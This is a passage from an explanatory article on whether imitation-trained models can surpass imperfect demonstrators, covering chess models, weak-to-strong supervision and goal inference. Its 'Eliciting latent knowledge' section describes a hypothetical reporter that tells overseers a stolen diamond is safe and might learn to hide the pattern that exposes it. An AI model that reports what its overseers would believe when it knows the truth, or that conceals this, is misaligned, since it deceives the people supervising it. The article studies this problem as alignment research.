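Transcendence is close to the strong standard. Cunningham argues that a model can easily meet the first three standards by reducing noise and combining expertise, but that it needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to meet the super-strong standard. The chess models are far from meeting the super-strong standard, because many people are rated far above 1500.

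Cunningham's model also shows how an imitator can do worse than its sources. If people write down only part of what they know, the imitator has less information than they do. If they write confidently outside their expertise, their guesses are mixed in with the specialists' answers. And on some subjects, the people who write the most are the least accurate. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as fact, presumably because astrologers write most of the text on the subject.

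### Asking for better than average

A majority vote selects whatever most people do. A model that can distinguish good demonstrators from bad ones could instead imitate the good ones, including in positions where most people make mistakes.

In the example of the trap that catches 60% of players, the average could hide a difference in skill. If 40% of players are strong and find the best move 85% of the time, while the rest find it 10% of the time, then 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 40% of players still find it overall. A model conditioned on the player being strong will find the best move 85% of the time at temperature 1, and every time near temperature zero. The training data are the same, but near temperature zero the model now picks the most common move among strong players instead of among all players.

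#### Labels for quality and source

Labeling the training data can give a model this information. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address before its text, then omits the addresses near the end of training so that the model also works without them. Models trained this way learned up to 33% faster. Prompting them with a suitable address improved their performance on some tasks and reduced harmful outputs.

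Labels can also describe quality directly. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) summarises several attempts. In one, Korbak and colleagues added scores based on human judgements, which made a model's text less toxic even when the prompt didn't specify a good score. In another, Allen-Zhu and Li marked "junk" documents with a special token, which helped a model use its capacity more efficiently.

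These results show that labels can steer a model towards its better sources, but not that it outperforms the best of them. If the highest score in the data is 9 out of 10, prompting the model for a 10 requires it to extrapolate. It might produce even better work, or it might exaggerate something that merely correlates with high scores, such as length.

#### Turning up a chess model's estimate of skill

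A model can also learn to estimate skill without skill labels. Karvonen trained a chess network on only the moves of 16 million games. From the network's internal activity, a simple classifier could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached only 69.3% with an untrained network, so the trained network had learned something about skill by predicting moves.

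Karvonen then changed the estimate by adding a "skill vector" to the network's activity during play. The vector was the network's average activity in 2,000 games by strong players minus its average in 2,000 games by weak ones. The table gives the network's win rate against Stockfish's easiest level over 5,000 games.

| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
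| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that when a game opened with 20 random moves, the network inferred that the players were terrible and continued the game badly. Similarly, a language model that inferred from a few typos that a writer was careless would continue the text carelessly. Raising the network's internal estimate of the players' skill recovered ability it already had. This helped much less in normal games, perhaps because the network was already playing about as well as it could.

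Newer versions of Maia take a player's rating as an input, so researchers can study the same network at different skill levels. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at low ratings but played the best move at high ones. They wanted to know whether the network still represented important features of the board when it imitated a weak player. Simple classifiers applied to its internal activity could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy at every rating.

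The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns this activity into moves. At the lowest ratings, the network then chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. The figure was still 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only the network's activity at the highest rating. Maia-2's activity therefore seems to contain most of the information needed for a good move even when it predicts a bad one.

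The researchers chose positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest setting and used the best moves as training targets, so the result doesn't mean that Maia-2 has a hidden ability to play better than its strongest demonstrators. They also trained a separate output layer for each concept, and these layers usually did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts.

Raising the rating may still change how a network works out its moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) found that raising Maia-3's rating input from 700 to 2500 made its choices depend more on later layers. The shift was largest, at 0.88 of a layer in an eight-layer network, for forks in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. The network also became less likely to leave a piece where the opponent could take it without losing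 anything in return. Better play may therefore involve more processing as well as a different use of the same information.

### From likely answers to correct ones

Lowering the temperature sharpens a language model's distribution over each next token, rather than over whole answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to one solution and 20% to each of three others, and those three start with the same word while the first starts with a different one. At $t = 0.5$, the model samples the shared first word $0.6^2 / (0.6^2 + 0.4^2) \approx 69\%$ of the time, so it usually misses the most probable solution.

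Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead raise the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the probability of the 40% solution rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. There are too many possible long answers to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards, and tends to keep the new version if the original model assigns it a higher probability.

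On tests of mathematics, coding and science, this nearly matched the gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and sometimes exceeded them. The program never checked whether an answer was correct. For these models, more probable solutions were often better, as we would expect if most errors were scattered. But all three models were small. One had already been through post-training, so the gains don't come from imitation alone.

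Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such programs don't sample accurately from the sharpened distribution in a realistic amount of time. A simpler method that repeatedly kept the most probable partial answers achieved most of the same gains. Training models to match the distribution more closely gave inconsistent results. It improved on ordinary low-temperature sampling only if the model already suited the task, since a probable answer is not much use if the model has learned the wrong method.

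Reinforcement learning may work partly by making good answers more probable. Karan and Du cite studies in which models trained this way did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts. In those cases, the original models could already produce the solutions, but not reliably.

By late 2026, AI models had proved major mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. Their developers had also used reinforcement learning, and the systems searched through many possible arguments, so these proofs don't show what imitation alone can achieve. A proof checker can reject an argument that most mathematicians would find natural and accept one that almost none would have written. A vote among imitated mathematicians would tend to accept the first and reject the second.

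## Can a model that knows more than its supervisor learn the truth from flawed labels?

Most answers can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can, so developers train models on answers from a supervisor, either a person or a weaker model. If the supervisor makes mistakes that the model could have avoided, training might lead the model to use what it knows, or it might teach the model to repeat the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

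### Two rules that fit the labels

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in 2021. Suppose a model is trained on answers from human labellers to take a few days of video and answer questions such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" The model could learn to give the true answer or the answer a labeller would give. If someone blackmails Alice in a way the labeller wouldn't notice, only a model that learned to give the true answer will mention it.

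Suppose people label 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 50 wrong. If their errors are predictable, for instance because they err whenever something blocks the camera, a model that predicts their answers can match all 1,000 labels. A model that answers correctly matches only 950, so training favours predicting the labeller. If the errors are random, neither model can predict them, and both match about 950 labels.

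Predictable errors matter more as the dataset grows. A truthful model that allows for a 5% error rate has an average loss of about 0.286 bits per label, the same as the best predictor of the typist who types "teh" 5% of the time. A model that predicts the labeller perfectly has a loss of zero. Even if the truthful model took 9,000 fewer bits to represent, a learner that minimises total description length would switch to predicting the labeller after about 31,000 labels, or about 790,000 if the error rate were 0.1%.

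Christiano suspected that answering truthfully would be a more complicated rule than predicting the labeller. A model that understands the world already represents people and how they answer questions, so it can use that knowledge to predict the labeller. To answer truthfully, it also needs a way to translate everything it represents into ordinary language. In Christiano's illustration, answering truthfully takes 10,000 bits and predicting the labeller takes 1,000.

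### Christiano's three steps

Christiano proposed changing training in three ways. It was an early sketch, and he doubted that the details would hold up.

The first step removes the simpler rule's advantage. The model gets two outputs, one for the true answer and one for the labeller's answer, and training requires them to agree on a set of carefully checked questions. Most conceivable people would use language wrongly, so requiring agreement rules out nearly all of them, and real people then take fewer bits to describe. If the rest of the model takes $N$ bits, the two outputs add 11,000 and the agreement requirement saves 10,000. The total is $N + 1{,}000$, the same as for a model that only predicts the labeller.

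The second step breaks this tie by labelling some questions more carefully, using extra cameras, several people and help from other AI systems. Some of these better labels correct an ordinary labeller's mistakes, so the first output can no longer match them all by predicting the ordinary labeller. The model could still learn to predict the careful process, including its remaining mistakes. Christiano hoped that predicting this process would be complicated enough to make the truth the simplest rule that fits, but he admitted that the assumptions were somewhat heroic.

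The third step aims to eliminate any remaining label errors that the model can identify. If a labeller miscounts the chairs in a room because one is hidden, and the model can't detect the hidden chair either, the wrong label gives the model no reason to predict the labeller's answer instead of the truth. Christiano suggested having people compare pairs of answers, with the model pointing out how they might be mistaken, and record a judgement only when they were confident.

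The bit counts are invented, and training a neural network only loosely resembles minimising description length. But if the counts are roughly right, the third step is essential, because the first step saves a fixed number of bits, while predictable errors take more bits to encode as the data grows.

### Direct translators and human simulators

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the contrast with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans protect the diamond, but others could replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To tell these plans apart, developers train a "reporter" to answer questions using the system's internal state.

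One possible reporter is a direct translator, which converts that internal state into human terms. If the system tracks what is at each point in space, the translator can look up the diamond's location and report whether it is inside the vault. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator outputs that the diamond is safe.

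The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so even perfect labels would not determine which one training produces. Any predictable mistake in the labels favours the simulator, because it would reproduce that mistake.

A human simulator might be detectable because it reports an odd combination of probabilities. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of stopping a robber, and a harmless-looking action gives it a 49% chance of fooling the camera. The video then shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the action would think tampering was no more likely than stopping the robber, so a simulator would report about a 25% chance of each and almost no chance of both. A direct translator would report a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of stopping the robber, and treat the two as independent. Developers could penalise the simulator's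 either-or pattern, but Christiano and colleagues describe how it might learn to hide the pattern.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats mislabelled data as easier to manage than choosing between two reporters that fit the training data equally well. It estimates that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples to learn honest answers can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Developers could also recheck the few examples that most influence the result. The report notes that Yudkowsky saw flawed labels as a more central obstacle for very powerful systems, because the best predictor of the labels will always take the labeller into account.

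People answered 6% of the TruthfulQA questions untruthfully, so reaching an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would take far more care than ordinary labelling does.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Testing this requires both a supervisor that knows less than the model it trains, and questions with known answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small models to supervise large ones. All were base models related to GPT-4, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

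The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, and called its performance the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

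A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of one means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer model was right 64.2% of the time when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% of the time when trained on correct labels. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

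The main experiments covered chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task used in training ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | With larger students | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
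| Chess puzzles | From near zero to above 40% | PGR fell | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Preferred chatbot answers | About 10%, and rarely above 20% | Little improvement | Training on the text of the answers first |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors but usually stayed well below their own ceilings. The poor results on chatbot answers are a concern because developers use predictions about such answers to decide what behaviour to reward.

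### How much of the supervisor do students copy?

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answers as their supervisors. If a student copied none of its supervisor's errors, the two would agree only where the supervisor was right. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

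When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before it had seen all the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment, so this isn't a usable method. The rise and fall in accuracy suggests that students learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

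Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have trouble fitting the mistakes of small ones, at least with limited data.

#### Rewarding confidence

To discourage copying, they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for sticking to its own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

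Here CE is the cross-entropy, $f$ is the probability the student gives to "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability, and $\hat{f}$ is the student's answer rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% but the student's rounded answer is "yes". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, so training reinforces the student's disagreement with the supervisor. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the supervisor's labels.

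On the language questions, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest supervisor trained the largest student. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. The loss was slightly harmful for smaller students. It reinforces whatever the student is confident about, so it should work only where the student's own judgement is usually better than the label. When the research group EleutherAI tried several modifications to training on a weaker supervisor's labels, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

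#### Same accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues then varied the type of error while keeping the labels equally accurate. In one experiment on science questions, they flipped labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels. In another, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers added random errors to this supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the arithmetic with 1,000 labels would suggest.

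Another experiment made copying trivially easy by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since the question does not normally include the supervisor's answer, but a model that could predict its supervisor perfectly would have the same information.

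### When does a student correct its teacher?

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises a 2024 theory in which a student model improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the student represents ten film reviews almost identically, and the teacher labels eight correctly and two wrongly. If the student has to give all ten the same label, copying the two errors would mean getting the other eight wrong, so its loss is lower if it labels all ten correctly. Theorists call this pseudo-label correction. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) pairs it with coverage expansion, in which the student extends what it has learned to cases the teacher's labels don't cover.

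Suppose the teacher takes sarcastic reviews literally and mislabels them all. A student that can recognise sarcasm could learn the rule "reverse the answer for sarcastic reviews" and copy every mistake, while a student that can't would find these errors hard to predict. Extra knowledge can therefore make a teacher's errors easier to copy. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that the harmful errors follow patterns the student represents well and the teacher does not.

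This account depends on the student being unable to fit the labels, but researchers disagree about why it can't. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing theories assume that the student has greater capacity, that its training penalises complexity more heavily or differently, or that training stops before the student learns the teacher's errors.

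Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove in simple models that a stronger penalty on complexity can be enough for a student to outperform its teacher. A teacher that overfits its training data produces erratic labels, and the student's stronger penalty smooths out the errors. They also describe a case in which the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and gets the harder ones from its own earlier training.

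*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% after learning from a teacher with 70% because the two know different things. If so, a student has less to gain from a teacher that shares its strengths and weaknesses. This explanation only partly fits the sarcasm example, because there the student's extra knowledge also helps it predict the teacher's mistakes.

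Systematic errors are difficult for all of these explanations. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, ordinary training on a weak supervisor's labels does not converge on the truth, because the student's earlier training and the labels are both biased and mixing them generally doesn't cancel the biases. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumed clean data, whereas real supervisors often rely on misleading cues, such as features linked to demographic groups. It finds that when they do, the student's advantage over its supervisor can disappear even with unlimited labels.

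#### Choosing which labels to use

Several newer methods try to keep the student from learning bad labels in the first place. This is difficult because supervisors tend to make mistakes on hard questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models overfit to wrong answers in mathematics, but that removing those answers can leave a poorer set of questions and weaken the student on hard problems. Its two-stage method improves both the answers and the questions, and it recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models.

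*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the supervisor's labels only for questions that the student can't already answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak supervisor's internal activity to judge how far to trust each label, and describes the results as nearly lossless. Developers can't use this method when the supervisor is a person, because they don't have access to that person's internal activity.

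### Are human mistakes harder to ignore?

Burns and colleagues point out that their student models never trained specifically to predict small language models. The students trained on enormous amounts of human writing, though, and future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A human supervisor's mistakes could therefore be much easier to copy than a small model's, and experiments with small models as supervisors could overestimate how well students avoid copying mistakes. Language models tend to repeat popular misconceptions, which shows that they already represent some human errors well.

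Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, so more capable models might be better at ignoring such mistakes. But Burns and colleagues see this trend as a reason for caution. If large models ignored the errors only because those errors were hard to imitate, the trend may not hold for errors that are easy to imitate.

An experiment with human supervisors provides better evidence. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) paid online workers to answer 1,000 written requests, giving them only one or two minutes for each. They then trained Llama 3 70B, an open model, on these answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. The trained model correctly described it as a machine learning method that combines many decision trees.

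The researchers used such improvements to repair the training data. They split the workers' answers in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the requests from the other half, because a model tends to repeat memorised mistakes when it sees the same request again. Workers then compared the old and new answers. The researchers replaced some of the old answers that lost and trained a new model on the result.

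In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence in more than 20% of comparisons. Repairing the data improved the final model more than training it directly on people's preferences did. In related experiments on mathematics, database code and safe responses to requests, small models replaced the workers. Students again outperformed their supervisors, but they copied some of the supervisors' errors and stayed well below their own ceilings. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without comparing them first, the models got worse, so even an unreliable supervisor's comparisons helped.

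The human results show that a model can sometimes improve on answers from real people, but not that the model is better overall, since workers were more confident on average when they chose the human answer. The workers' mistakes also came largely from rushing through requests that people can handle. Someone who supervises work beyond human understanding may make the same mistake every time, however long they spend, and the model may have read text by many other people who make it.

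## How can a person's goal be inferred from behaviour that contains mistakes?

A model trained on people's answers or actions might infer what they wanted, but training doesn't directly reward that. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer it by looking for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. A reward function gives each action in each situation a score, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and looks for behaviour that scores well. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, developers can then train a machine to score as high as possible on the inferred reward function, so it need not repeat the demonstrator's mistakes.

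This is noisy-channel inference applied to actions. The goal is the message, the behaviour is the signal, and the error model gives the probability that someone with a certain goal would act in a certain way. If a person takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in situations $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the probability of a reward function $R$ is

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

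Here $P(R)$ is the prior, and the other terms come from the error model. If the error model allowed no mistakes, one bad move would rule out the possibility that a chess player wants to win.

### Careless choices and weak preferences

The usual error model takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta R(a))$$

Here $R(a)$ is the total reward expected from action $a$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best action. $\beta$ works like one divided by the temperature of a language model.

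Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model,

$$\beta\,(R_A - R_B) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The person could prefer A by 1.7 and choose carelessly ($\beta = 0.5$), or prefer it by 0.17 and choose carefully ($\beta = 5$). Watching more choices gives a more precise estimate of the product of preference and $\beta$, which is 0.85 in both cases, but doesn't separate the two.

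The ratio between preferences is often enough. If the same person picks A over C 90% of the time, the product of $\beta$ and the gap between A and C is about 2.2, so that gap is 2.6 times the gap between A and B. But this assumes the person is equally careful in both choices. The choices alone also cannot rule out a negative $\beta$, which would describe someone who prefers B and tends to choose the worse option, even though this sounds absurd.

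The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random and serious ones as rare, so it works poorly for people who keep making the same serious mistake. With $\beta = 1$ and two options, a person chooses an option whose reward is lower by 3 about 5% of the time. Ten such choices in a row would happen with a probability of less than one in ten trillion. A program that used this error model would infer that the person wanted the worse option.

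### Short-sighted plans, confused goals and false beliefs

Better error models describe how people make mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues studied a game in which a character walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. A short-sighted player may use a key on the first of two doors and get stuck at the second.

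The standard Boltzmann approach assumes the player has worked out the consequences of every move and errs only in choosing which one to make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume the player plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out those steps, and then plans again. Their program keeps a set of guesses about the player's goal and current plan, extends them as the player makes new moves, and drops those that no longer fit the moves.

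In a pilot study, eight people watched ten sequences of moves and judged which gem the character wanted. The program's estimates correlated with their judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann version. A second test used games played by five people. Three-quarters of the way through a game, the program's best guess was right 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in a game with five possible goals.

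*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two kinds of mistake to short-sighted planning. A player can temporarily confuse the goal with something similar, or slip while carrying out a good plan. In one experiment, 18 people watched 16 animations of the gem game and chose the most likely goal at each pause. In another, 27 people watched a character stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

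The full model's judgements had a correlation of 0.87 with people's in the gem game and 0.86 in the spelling game. In one animation, the character wanted the red gem but wasted a key on the first door, which put the gem out of reach. Both people and the full model identified the goal as soon as the door opened. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could still get. When a character trying to spell "pear" stacked "paer", the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, since it took fewer moves to reach from "paer".

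People could infer the goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. When asked about mistakes in the spelling game, participants correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

These experiments mainly test whether a model judges goals as people do, using mistakes that the researchers staged. The short list of possible goals also made the task much easier, because a character who spelled "paer" had to be attempting one of five known words. Most human behaviour doesn't come with such a list.

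People may also act sensibly on false beliefs about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this with Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners play as if gravity were weaker than it is, and crash. The paper's method estimates the physics under which these players' moves would have been nearly right. It can then infer where a player is trying to go and fire the thrusters that will take the spacecraft there under the game's real physics.

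Twelve people played with and without this help. They landed successfully more often with it, and their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The method had estimated that players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Players may have believed this, or they may have understood the physics but been unable to keep up. Reddy and colleagues partly allow for the second possibility when they suggest that people may plan with a simplified version of physics they know.

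To learn a player's beliefs, the program first had to observe the player attempting tasks with known goals. In a simulation, a method that tried to infer goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first. Even with known goals, one task was not enough, because the belief that every button led straight to the target would explain any behaviour.

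All of these error models also assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed, although beginners improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what people want while they are still learning how to get it.

### Methods that aim past the demonstrator

An inferred goal is most useful if it leads to better behaviour than the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward function that gives higher totals to the better demonstrations, then trains a program to get the highest total it can. If the better demonstrations in a driving game get further along the road, the reward function can favour distance, and the program can learn to drive further than any demonstrator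 did.

T-REX considerably outperformed its demonstrators on Atari video games and tolerated a modest number of ranking errors. It also worked when a gradually improving learner's attempts were ranked by time, on the assumption that later attempts were better. The program can use the ranking to infer what counts as improvement, which it cannot do from unranked demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for conditions under which several imperfect demonstrators of differing skill could provide enough information instead.

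*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, the method behind the air hockey robot, uses neither a ranking nor a reward function. It looks for one consistent policy behind the demonstrations. For every recorded action $a$ in situation $s$, let $C(s,a)$ be the set of actions within a distance $\Delta$ of it. The algorithm trains a network to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{(s,a)}\;\sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} \hat{\pi}(a' \mid s)\,\log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

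where $\pi$ is the probability the network gives to an action, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the same probability rescaled so that the actions in the set add up to one. The loss is lowest when the network confidently chooses a single action from the set, and any action in the set will do. Like the confidence loss for students of weak supervisors, it reinforces what the network already favours.

Suppose a person moves the paddle at speed 0.4 in one situation and 0.6 in another that is almost the same. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains the network to reproduce the difference. With $\Delta = 0.15$, the allowed ranges are 0.25 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.75, so the network can use a speed of 0.5 in both. With $\Delta = 0.05$, the ranges don't overlap, and the network has to use different speeds. At $\Delta = 0$, the method is the same as ordinary behaviour cloning. If $\Delta$ is large enough for every range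 to include every action, the network can minimise the loss by ignoring the demonstrations and always taking the same action.

In the air hockey experiment, 20 people each controlled the robot arm with a joystick for two minutes. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained the robot on 200 to 3,200 recorded actions. They compared the new method with ordinary behaviour cloning and two other methods designed for imperfect demonstrations, testing each 50 times. The robot hit the puck significantly more often with the new method than with the others, and took less time per hit. On distance moved per hit, the new method only tied with one of the other methods, which had barely moved the arm.

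In simulations, the method usually beat the alternatives too. The main exception was when the demonstrator acted perfectly apart from occasional random moves. In that case, a method that favoured the most common actions sometimes did better, for the same reason that low-temperature sampling removes scattered errors.

The researchers didn't compare the robot's play with that of its human teachers, so the hockey results don't show that it outperformed them. Consistency also can't reveal an error that every demonstrator shares, such as swinging slightly late. The researchers recommend starting with a low $\Delta$ and raising it while performance improves, because if the value is too high, the robot can perform worse than it would with ordinary behaviour cloning. The designer must already know what the robot is supposed to do to judge whether its performance is improving.

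### Why perfect prediction is not enough

In a 2015 essay, Christiano describes what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any possible series of experiences. Christiano considers the problem wide open even with every practical obstacle removed.

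A perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only allows a machine to mimic that person, even though more accurate models are usually better. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of the person's errors. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought, because only it specifies which parts of the behaviour to leave out.

Standard training can't supply a model of a person's errors, because it rewards predicting behaviour, not dividing it correctly into goals and mistakes. Suppose a father playing chess with his daughter keeps leaving his queen undefended. He may be a poor player, or he may be letting her win. If both explanations predict the same moves, predictive accuracy can't show which is right, but a helpful chess program should warn him only if he is trying to win.

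#### The proof about simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. The behaviour is then $\pi = p(R)$. Some planner can produce any given behaviour from any given reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. They prove that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the data equally well, doesn't solve this problem.

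The table applies some of their pairs to a beginner at chess. Every row predicts exactly the same moves.

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Makes a beginner's mistakes | Suggest better moves |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfect | Repeat them, blunders included |
| None | Makes these moves whatever the goal | Anything |
| To lose | Makes a beginner's mistakes in reverse | Lose as quickly as possible |

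Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair. Suppose the shortest description of everything the beginner would do takes a million bits. Any pair that generates this behaviour has to contain that information, so it can't be much shorter. The pair in the second row needs only the behaviour and a brief instruction to reward it, which might add a few hundred bits. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the last row, also takes only a brief instruction. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants to win from someone who wants to lose.

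The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. Their reason is that the behaviour doesn't settle what counts as a mistake. People in different cultures judge this differently, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

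### What happens when the error model is wrong?

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give examples of how a plausible model of human error can lead to inferring the wrong goal. In one, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last. They ran a program that assumed she acted optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it gave a high probability that she hardly cared about the paper. When she finished it, the program attributed her whole record to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. Another version, which allowed that people may give too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

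Testing predictions may not expose a wrongly inferred goal. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A theory with the right goal but small errors about the plan could easily score lower. The wrong theory would eventually fail, for instance if a shortcut appeared and the person took it.

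A wrong theory of what a person values might always predict their behaviour correctly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but he may smoke because he is addicted or in denial about the risks. An assistant that kept offering him cigarettes would be acting on an accurate prediction, but might not be giving him what he values.

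If every error model is somewhat wrong, it matters how much a small inaccuracy can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, the inferred reward can be badly wrong however little the error model differs from the person's real behaviour. But the proof uses a contrived person whose oddities affect exactly the actions that happened to be recorded.

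They also prove a more encouraging result:

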